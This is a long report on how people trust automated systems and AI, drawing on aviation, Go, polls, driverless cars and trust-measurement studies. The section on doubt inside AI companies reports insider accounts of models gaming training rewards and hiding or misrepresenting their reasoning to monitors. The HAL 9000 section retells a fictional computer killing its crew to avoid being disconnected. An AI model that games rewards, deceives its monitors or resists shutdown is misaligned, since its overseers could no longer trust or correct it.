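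Any opaque system can be unsettling if it is unpredictable, even if nobody thinks it has a mind. The A321's pilots had good reason to be alarmed when its stall protection pushed the nose down. This kind of unease should fall when people can switch the system off or learn what it will do next. It is also the only kind that bears directly on whether to rely on a system, because a crew cannot plan around the failures of a machine it cannot predict. Seeming to have feelings or beating a champion does not make a machine less reliable.

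### Working beside a machine that is better at the job

Professional Go players were among the first experts to face a machine that was clearly better than they were. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that hardly any professional would have chosen. AlphaGo itself estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful.

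AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one. The move probably seemed so strange because it was unpredictable and because it showed a machine being creative in a game that people had thought too subtle for computers. Perceived feeling cannot explain the reaction, since the program had shown no emotion.

When Lee retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best human player, there was an entity he could not defeat. He did not doubt the machine's ability, and he described something closer to a loss of purpose than to eeriness. Many other professionals began training with Go programs. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals had played better and more original moves since programs overtook them.

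Mathematicians later had a similar experience with language models. At a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, the number theorist Ken Ono gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a model far weaker than today's best, a problem he thought suitable for a doctoral student. The model worked through a simpler version first, then solved the full problem within minutes. Ono told *Scientific American* that this was how a scientist reasons, and that it was frightening. He also worried that people would accept the model's answers because of their confident tone. Later that year he joined a start-up that builds AI for mathematics.

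Ono had two separate worries. Better evidence of accuracy would have eased the second but might have worsened the first, because he was frightened by how well the model did. Fear for one's job is a third worry, which a guarantee of employment would relieve without easing either of Ono's. A crew member who says that a system "bothers" them could mean any of these, and the right response depends on which.

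In surveys of other professions, people doubt AI's reliability more than they fear being replaced by it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84 per cent used AI tools or planned to, but 46 per cent distrusted the accuracy of the output, compared with 33 per cent who trusted it. Nearly two thirds did not consider AI a threat to their jobs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an AI interviewer to question 125 scientists in late 2025, and their answers were similar. Doubts about reliability were the main obstacle to use in about four fifths of the interviews, but around nine in ten scientists wanted more help from AI. Anthropic has an interest in finding such demand, and people may be politer about AI when an AI is interviewing them. Surveys like these seldom ask about eeriness, so little is known about how common it is among people who use AI for a living.

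### HAL 9000

The best-known crew that distrusts its onboard computer is in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. HAL has no face, only a calm voice and a red camera lens in each room. When a television interviewer asks whether HAL has feelings, the astronaut Dave Bowman replies that it acts as if it does, but that nobody can know. The lens may strengthen the impression that HAL has feelings. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of realistic humanoid robots in which people were far more likely to credit a robot with feelings and independent action if it had eyes.

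The crew distrusts HAL for a more ordinary reason. HAL predicts that a part of the ship's antenna will soon fail, but the astronauts bring the part inside and find nothing wrong with it. An identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole then shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window.

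The astronauts have good grounds for their suspicion. An inspection has contradicted one of HAL's predictions, and they have a second opinion from outside the ship, much as the A321's pilots could check their airspeed against the handbook. HAL's explanation rests only on its own record. But the astronauts have no safe way to act on their doubts, because HAL controls the doors and the life support. It kills Poole and the three crew members in hibernation before Bowman disconnects it.

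Many people assume that stories like this one have made the public wary of AI. Ratajczyk argues that old associations still shape how people see artificial agents, and points out that the word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because almost everyone has grown up with such stories, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

In a 2015 field experiment by Mara and Appel, people read a science-fiction story, a factual leaflet or nothing before meeting a humanlike robot. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. Fiction can therefore improve people's first reaction to a robot. It is much harder to find evidence that HAL has made any real crew less willing to rely on a computer.

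### Whether unease changes what people do

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust, 41 of which tested for a link between the two. Seventeen found that eeriness affected trust directly, and ten found no effect. Twenty-four found an effect that was indirect or depended on other factors, such as the setting or the person's age (some studies fell into two groups). In one study of 255 participants, younger and middle-aged people trusted nearly human robot faces less, but those aged 60 and over trusted robots more the more human they looked.

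Alipour and colleagues consider an investment game by Mathur and Reichling perhaps the strongest evidence of a direct effect. Participants saw a picture of a robot's face and decided how much of a virtual 100 dollars to entrust to it. They entrusted less when the face fell in the uncanny valley, but the face was all they knew about the robot.

An agent's appearance seems to matter less once people have better evidence about it. The review also describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people received advice while doing a task. They tended to say they trusted an agent more when it looked more human, but how far they trusted its advice in practice depended mainly on the quality of that advice. None of the 53 studies measured trust through people's behaviour while they dealt with a live agent, as a crew does. The surveys of developers and scientists suggest that people can use a system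 heavily despite serious reservations about it.

There is even less evidence on whether unease fades. In both of Grundke and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoyed technology saw less difference between the robot with a mind and the tool. In the German sample, the difference was about 2.0 points for people with little interest in technology and 1.0 for enthusiasts. Experience with machines may have made the enthusiasts calmer, or calmer people may be more likely to take up technology. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first weeks with a system until using it became routine.

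## How institutions, reputation and social position shape distrust

Most people affected by AI have no independent way to check it, unlike a flight crew, who can compare a suspect computer with their other instruments. A patient may not know that software analysed the scan, and someone applying for a loan never sees the model that scored the application. They can judge the system only by what they know of its makers, the organisations that use it and the regulators who oversee both.

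Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that nearly everyone is in this position. Trust researchers usually imagine a user who assesses a particular system, decides whether to accept the risk and then acts. Members of the public, they argue, face obstacles at every step. They lack the expertise to assess one system, let alone all the systems they meet without noticing, and they cannot weigh risks they do not understand. They also rarely choose to adopt AI, because it comes inside services they already depend on. Many patients seem to feel they have little choice. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how much say they had over whether a doctor or other provider used AI in their care, 54 per cent answered "not too much" or "none".

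Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who studied how people manage in societies too complex for them to check everything. A patient accepts a prescription from a doctor she has never met because she recognises the white coat and believes that the profession can and does punish doctors who break its rules. If rule-breakers go unpunished, people are no longer reassured by the rules. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public distrusts AI mainly because regulation is weak, and that it matters little whether people understand algorithms. This is a theory, though polls can test parts of it.

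### Paper mills in the 1980s

Skilled workers can end up in a similar position when a computer comes between them and a process they used to judge for themselves. This happened to the paper-mill operators in Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), who had judged pulp by its feel, smell and colour. The new systems moved them into control rooms, where the process appeared as numbers on a screen.

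Zuboff called the old knowledge action-centred skill, because people gained it by handling the material and could use it only when they were there. Working from a screen required what she called intellective skill, the ability to reason from symbols about things out of sight, so experienced operators could become beginners again. Many doubted whether the numbers matched what was in the vats, and some went out to look. This was a sensible way to treat a new instrument, because they were checking its readings against evidence they already had reason to trust.

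In one mill, a pair of doors kept the bleach plant's fumes out of the control room. The outer door opened only after the inner one had shut. The men would not wait, and they forced the outer door open with their hands and shoulders so often that after three years it no longer closed tightly.

The computers also gave managers information that only operators had once known, and let them review an operator's decisions without visiting the floor. Zuboff argued that a mill could use this information to teach its workers more about the process, or to supervise and replace them. Operators might therefore distrust the system because they doubted its readings, or because they believed the readings but doubted management's reasons for wanting them. They could check the readings by walking to the vats, but this would not resolve their doubts about management.

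### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied how the United States came to believe in the accuracy of its nuclear missiles, plots people's uncertainty about a piece of technical knowledge against their distance from where it is produced. Uncertainty is high among the producers, who know what assumptions went into the result. It is low among people who rely on the result without having produced it, and it rises again among people alienated from the technology or the institutions behind it. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to hold the natural-seeming view that people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and those who know nothing about it fear it.

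People who worked on the missile accuracy figures were often less sure of them than people who only used them. The strongest doubts came from outsiders such as Barry Goldwater, a supporter of bomber aircraft who made missile reliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. If the pattern holds for onboard systems, the managers who bought the system and the crew who use it may be the most confident, perhaps partly because they have never seen the test data.

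*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post, points out a flaw in MacKenzie's horizontal axis. Distance from the work explains why a general might be more confident than an engineer, but it doesn't explain Goldwater's doubts, which came from his politics and his preference for bombers. The curve places the engineer's doubts and Goldwater's on a single scale of distance, even though they have different causes.

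Producers are not always the best judges either. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed people who build and use climate models, and found that modellers were sometimes less able than users to see their own models' shortcomings. She also found it hard to say who was a producer, because several groups contribute to each model. Producers can also doubt a model and still use it. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that "the more you know about models, the less you trust them", yet she continues to rely on them. She knows which parts to question, and the A321's pilots needed their trust to be specific in the same way.

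### Doubt inside AI companies

AI companies offer a current test of the trough. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests and were getting better at gaming the rewards used in training. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

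MacKenzie would predict high uncertainty among producers. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted an insider who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems.

But the match is loose, because MacKenzie's engineers and generals disagreed about the same missiles, whereas these employees fear models that the public has never used. A customer who trusts a released model and an employee who fears an unreleased one could both be right. The employees also doubt their own employers. Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. These people produce the technology and are partly alienated from the institution that owns it, so they belong at both ends of the curve.

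Executives are harder to place. They are committed to the technology and a step removed from the tests, so the trough predicts that they will be confident, and some of Mills's sources describe them that way. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, a trough measured from public statements would partly reflect who speaks freely.

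Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small share of the companies' staff, and alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What Americans tell pollsters

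Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults in March 2026. It found that 51 per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Asked how much of the time they thought they could trust the information AI generates, 21 per cent said most or almost all of the time, 49 per cent said only some of the time, and 27 per cent said hardly ever. Quinnipiac University's trend figures (2026) put the first group at 22 per cent in April 2025, so trust stayed flat while this use rose by 14 points. Relying on a source one trusts only some of the time is not necessarily misuse if one checks what it produces.

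When another question asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent still wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14 per cent wanted only a human and 3 per cent wanted only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw the demand for a human as a sign of distrust. It may be, but a person who is less accurate overall can still catch some of the AI's mistakes, and a patient can hold a doctor responsible. Only the 14 per cent showed algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they preferred the less accurate option to the more accurate one.

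People seem more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In a February survey of 5,119 adults for Pew, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 per cent expected a negative effect on them personally (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In an autumn poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 49 per cent called it bad for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

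In February, 59 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had not too much confidence, or none, in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that in November 33 per cent were confident that technology leaders would act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group the survey asked about.

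Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, describes a CNBC poll that asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 per cent saying they trusted him. Alex Karp of Palantir did worst, with 81 per cent saying they did not trust him, and 69 per cent said the same of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Few respondents can have had much evidence about how these executives handle safety, so the answers probably reflect general reputation.

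### Driverless cars and the people who ride in them

Driverless cars let us compare people who have tried a system with people who have only heard of it. Each year the American Automobile Association (AAA) asks drivers how they feel about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said they were afraid rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, then fell to 66 per cent in 2024 and 61 per cent in 2025. In 2025 only 13 per cent said they would trust the vehicle, and the rest were unsure. Very few drivers had ridden in one, so the rise in 2023 can hardly have come from personal experience.

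In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report the results of the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 25 per cent said they would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, nearly double AAA's 13 per cent. The difference does not show that trust has doubled, because AAA asked drivers whether they would trust the vehicle, fear it or feel unsure, while the newer survey asked all adults to rate their comfort on a five-point scale.

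The gap in comfort between riders and non-riders is much larger than the change in AAA's figures. About 7 per cent of adults had ridden in a self-driving car. Of those riders, 72 per cent said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of other adults. Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort. But experience may not be the cause of that comfort, because people who already trusted the cars were presumably more willing to ride in one.

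If riding changed nobody's mind and selection produced the whole gap in the survey, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. Seven per cent of adults have ridden, and 72 per cent of those riders feel comfortable, so comfortable riders make up about 5 per cent of adults. They are a fifth of all the adults who feel comfortable. Among adults who do not feel comfortable, fewer than 3 per cent have ridden.

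A ratio of eight is large but plausible. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Riders were also richer and more often male, and richer people and men reported more comfort in general. Differences in who chose to ride could therefore explain much of the gap, although a good first ride probably reassures some people too. To separate these effects, researchers could survey the same people before and after their first ride, or offer free rides to randomly chosen people.

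Three in four adults wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to think AI-powered transport is more reliable, but they were just as likely to want these safeguards.

### Ignorance or reasonable doubt

People may distrust AI because they do not know how reliable it is, in which case test results and experience should reassure them. They may instead doubt that its makers mean well or will answer for harm, and a better accuracy figure does not address that doubt. Quinnipiac's results help distinguish these explanations because the interviewers also asked people how much they knew about AI.

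| Per cent of each group | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 25 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Hardly ever trust it | 25 | 20 | 25 | 44 |
| Very concerned about AI | 50 | 39 | 35 | 31 |
| Say the people leading AI do not represent their interests | 64 | 55 | 43 | 29 |
| Say those people do represent their interests | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

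Ignorance seems to explain some of the distrust. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were twice as likely to trust its output as those who said they knew hardly anything. Yet about three quarters of the most knowledgeable group still did not trust it most of the time, and half were very concerned about AI. In the second row, distrust is lowest among people who said they knew a good amount, but only about 200 respondents claimed to know a great deal, so this five-point dip could easily be chance.

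Among people who gave an opinion, those who knew more about AI were slightly less suspicious of its leaders, though the great majority were still suspicious. In the most knowledgeable group, 88 per cent said the leaders did not represent them, compared with 97 per cent in the least knowledgeable. When everyone is counted, distrust appears to double with knowledge, but mostly because people who knew more were more likely to give an opinion.

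Changes in partisan opinion are better evidence that people are judging institutions. In 2024 Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the parties had swapped places by February 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Both parties' supporters had access to the same AI systems, so differences between the systems cannot explain the swap. The swap does not show that their doubts were reasonable, since many people may simply distrust a government they did not vote for.

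In a September Quinnipiac poll reported by the Arabic-language outlet Elbalad News, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. These answers fit Knowles and Richards's theory. So do the fears of the companies' own staff, who presumably understand the technology but still doubt their executives' motives.

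None of this evidence comes from an experiment. A direct test would show people the same accuracy figures for the same system, vary whether an independent auditor had confirmed them and whether the maker would pay for failures, and measure how much trust changed. If trust depended mostly on the accuracy figures, ignorance would be the better explanation for distrust.

Good reasons to distrust an institution can lead people to the wrong conclusion about its product. An opinion article in IPS Journal gives the example of genetically modified food, which about 88 per cent of scientists in one survey considered safe. The share of Americans who agreed fell to 37 per cent by 2014 and 27 per cent by 2020. Someone may be right that a seed company puts profit first but wrong that its maize is dangerous. Similarly, people can learn little from a carmaker's motives about whether its car will brake in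 time, but a good deal about whether the company would admit a braking failure.

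## Measuring whether a crew's trust fits the system

Someone responsible for a vehicle needs to know whether its crew trusts a particular system about as much as it deserves. Opinion polls don't measure this, because they record how people feel about AI and its makers in general. An assessor can ask the crew members how much they trust the system, watch how they behave, and compare both with how well the system performs. Answers and behaviour are fairly easy to collect, but only the comparison can show whether trust is too high or too low.

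### Asking the crew

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogues about thirty ways to measure trust, more than half of which rely on self-reports. Researchers most often write their own question, usually a single one asking how much the person trusts the system. The published questionnaire they use most, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that using it will lead to harm.

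Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. Each of 1,485 Americans watched one video of a chatbot and one of a driverless car, with one of the two behaving well and the other badly. The bad chatbot got simple facts wrong, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

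The questionnaire easily distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one, and 4.1 and 2.1 for the good and bad cars. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a statistical model that separated them fitted the answers better than one that combined them. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust. They admit that the split may come partly from the wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements.

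Merging trust and distrust ratings into one score can hide how well an astronaut knows the system. An astronaut who has never used a diagnostic assistant may give low ratings for both. Another may give high ratings for both because the assistant diagnoses pump faults well and sensor faults badly. Both merged scores would be near the middle of the scale, although only the second astronaut knows the system well.

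Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of studies change the wording of a tested questionnaire, and researchers rarely check that the new version still works. Filling in 12 ratings also interrupts the job, so people usually do it afterwards, from memory. Kohn and colleagues describe a quicker method in which people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They also recommend asking people how confident they are in doing the task themselves, since operators tend to hand a task to the machine when they trust it more than their own ability.

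The hardest problem is that a trust score has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that is correct nine times in ten. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers on calibration and found that researchers most commonly checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can pass that test while trusting both systems far too much. Other researchers measured how closely trust followed changes in reliability, but someone whose trust follows every change may still overreact to each one.

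Eighteen of the papers avoided the problem by working out the best behaviour and measuring how far people departed from it. In one experiment, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could leave some to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images people should hand over. This method requires a task with known rewards, and it measures reliance rather than trust. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies.

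### Watching what the crew does

An assessor can log behaviour without interrupting anyone. Common measures are how often the crew takes over from the system, follows its recommendations, hands it work and checks its output. Assessors usually treat takeovers and checking as signs of distrust, but Kohn and colleagues point out that workload and risk affect them too. A crew with too little to do may check the system more, and people tend to rely more on themselves when risk is high.

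People's stated trust in a system often differs from how much they rely on it. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a reading test in which people could get help from a chatbot. Their stated trust differed so much from their use of the chatbot that the researchers spoke of a "trust reliance paradox". When a crew's ratings and behaviour disagree, the assessor should find out why before deciding which to believe.

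*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the same person may rely on a system at one moment and not the next. An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board. Ribbit, the Canadian company where several of the researchers work, fitted a two-seat light aeroplane with a system that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Flight tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of data. Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from the flights. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust the situation had required.

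In the model that Wang and colleagues use, a person intervenes when their trust in the system is below a threshold, which rises with risk and workload. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 for a whole flight. If the threshold is 0.4 in cruise and 0.8 on landing, the pilot will leave the system alone in cruise and take over on landing.

The thresholds did vary in this way between phases of flight. During take-off, the test pilot's hands hovered over the disengage switch, ready to take manual control. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off caused distrust even when it was safe. In cruise, the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot, and trust slowly grew. The threshold rose fastest and peaked during landing.

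Some of the pilots' behaviour had little to do with whether the system was reliable. On the ground, where the threshold was usually very low, the test pilot sometimes took over because the system accelerated and braked more gently than he or she liked, although the engineers thought it was taxiing as it should. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, pilots accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew the system had finer control. An assessor who only counted takeovers would confuse impatience with fear of a crash, so it is better to count them separately for each phase and ask the pilot for the reason.

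The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants reconstructed it afterwards, partly from the autopilot disengagements and body language that the model is supposed to explain. A hand near the switch counts as evidence of a high threshold, which is then used to explain why the hand was there. A careful pilot might also guard the switch at take-off no matter how much they trusted the system. Without separate measurements of trust and the threshold, any takeover fits the model, because it can be attributed to either a fall in trust or a rise in the threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred trust after the event, and they plan studies to measure it.

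### Comparing acceptance with performance

A crew can accept an assistant's answers about as often as the assistant is right and still accept most of its errors. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 100 faults and gets 90 right, and the crew accepts 85 of the right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The crew's overall acceptance rate, 93 per cent, is close to the assistant's 90 per cent accuracy.

A second crew could have the same overall acceptance rate but be much better at catching errors. The table treats each diagnosis as a choice between two possibilities, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves the crew with the right one.

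| | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Overall acceptance | 93% | 93% |
| Correct final decisions | 87 | 95 |

The first crew would have made more correct decisions, 90, if it had accepted every answer. It caught two wrong answers but also rejected five right ones. That is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it may when the question is whether an engine is safe to start.

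Matching a crew's acceptance rate to the assistant's accuracy is not a sensible goal. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, have designed a game that would put trust, the share of work people hand over and the system's capability on comparable scales. This would make the numbers easier to compare, but equal numbers would not guarantee good decisions. If an assistant were right 90 per cent of the time, a crew that accepted 90 per cent of its answers at random would match its accuracy but make only 82 correct decisions in every 100, on average.

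Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general tendency to accept. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of right answers that the crew accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The sensitivity, *d′*, is zero if the crew accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The criterion, *c*, is negative if the crew leans towards accepting. Both crews lean that way, with criteria of about −1.2 and −1.0, but the first crew's sensitivity is only 0.75 and the second's is 2.5. The first crew needs a better way to spot errors, because telling it to trust the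 assistant less would make it reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

These figures are uncertain because the assistant made only ten errors. A crew that accepts 8 of the 10 could plausibly have a long-run rate of accepting errors anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. A more accurate assistant makes errors less often, so an assessor must wait longer to learn how the crew handles them, unless the assessor plants errors in a simulator.

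Even separate scores for right and wrong answers do not show whether the assistant influenced the crew. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that agreement is not clear evidence of reliance when the person had already reached the same answer. To address this, researchers can have the crew record its own diagnosis before it sees the assistant's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 did this.

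Suppose the first crew does so and is initially right about 79 of the 100 faults. The assistant is also right about 75 of those. Only the crew is right about the other 4, and it abandons its answer on 2 of them. Only the assistant is right about another 15 faults, and the crew switches to its answer on 10 of them. On the remaining 6, the crew and the assistant make the same mistake.

The assistant therefore misled the crew in only two of the eight cases where the crew accepted its errors. It also raised the number of correct decisions from 79 to 87. Raees and Papangelis call the share of useful switches relative AI reliance, which is 10 out of 15 here. Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which the crew rightly kept its own answer, is 2 out of 4. An assessor who looked only at the 80 per cent figure would have blamed over-reliance for mistakes most of which the crew would have made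 anyway.

People who disagree with an AI system often give it too little weight. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they tended to keep their own answer whether or not it was right. They kept it 80 per cent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong.

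Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and the AI decide separately, so that the result does not depend on how well people judge advice. If the two disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer makes the decision. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it did worse in cases where the AI was wrong. It also needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and a small crew may not have anyone to spare.

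Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often recruited online. A crew that knows its equipment may be better at spotting errors, so the crew's own record is a better guide than the averages from these studies.

### Whether agreement measures trust

Some researchers want systems to measure, during use, whether people's trust in them fits. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps one score for the user's trust and another for its own trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. If the scores differ by more than a small amount, it reports that the user trusts it too much or too little and displays a warning or reassurance. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps in total.

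All 15 sessions began with a report that users trusted the chatbot too little, before anyone had exchanged a message with it. The chatbot's trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while the users' trust scores, from a questionnaire, averaged 0.66. The users had described themselves as fairly willing to trust the chatbot. The gap existed because the researchers had subtracted a questionnaire score from a test score, although the two do not have the same unit.

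Later scores were also hard to interpret. The chatbot's trustworthiness score fell 25 times, usually because observers had secretly introduced a flaw, and the user's trust score stayed the same after 16 of these falls. The users may have missed the flaws, or the trust score may have been too crude to reflect their doubts, since about 85 per cent of its weight came from whether they accepted or rejected the answers. The trustworthiness score was no more reliable, because it depended on the observers' opinions of how serious each flaw was. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between the scores does not show which score is wrong.

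Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection to this kind of research in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, arguing that researchers claim to study both trust and reliance but measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how often people agree with a system. They also think that calibration makes sense only for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. In large-world problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want, so there may be no correct answer to judge the system against.

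In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the answer was well placed, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. The hiker could have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience. A study that recorded only whether the hiker followed the advice would have missed the poor choice of question, the other options and the injury.

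Benk and Sokol are right that agreement alone does not measure trust, since the crew may have reached the same answer independently or been too busy to object. An assessor can therefore measure more than agreement by recording the crew's first judgement, scoring right and wrong answers separately, and asking people why they took over. Making the assistant worse in a simulator would also show whether the crew's trust falls when it should.

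The argument about large-world problems limits where these scores apply, but many questions on board a vehicle, such as whether a valve is stuck, have answers that someone can check later. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for such well-defined problems. On the A321, an assessor could have scored a diagnostic assistant on whether two sensors had frozen. Whether to switch off an air data unit in flight was a much less well-defined question.

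For decisions like that, an assessor has to look at how the crew decided, including what it checked and which alternatives it considered. Benk and Sokol concede that this is hard, because people tend to judge a decision by its result. The A321's pilots checked their airspeed before they switched the unit off, which would have been good practice even if the flight had ended badly.

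## Testing the system before a crew depends on it

To judge whether a crew trusts a system too much, an assessor needs to know how well the system works, preferably before anyone's safety depends on it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" that makes this difficult in spaceflight. Engineers can't test an autonomous system thoroughly unless operators let it do something, but operators won't let it do much without that testing.

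The usual approach is to test in stages, starting where a mistake does no harm. Hobbs and colleagues took a real system through most of the stages. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, to teach a neural network where to point a small satellite. Their framework requires a system to meet criteria before it moves to the next stage, but it sets no thresholds, so each project has to decide what result would stop it.

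### Conditions, harms and authority

The first stage is to write down the operating conditions and a ranked list of the harms to avoid. The satellite had to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into a test in orbit, the Sun came too close to the target, and the network broke the first requirement to meet the second. That was correct because avoiding the Sun was the safety limit, but a tester who had not ranked the two requirements might have recorded a failure.

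A written list cannot cover conditions that nobody has thought of, such as two of an aircraft's vanes freezing at the same angle. But testing is pointless until the team can say where the system's job ends and which of two harms is worse, because without those answers nobody could tell whether the system had passed.

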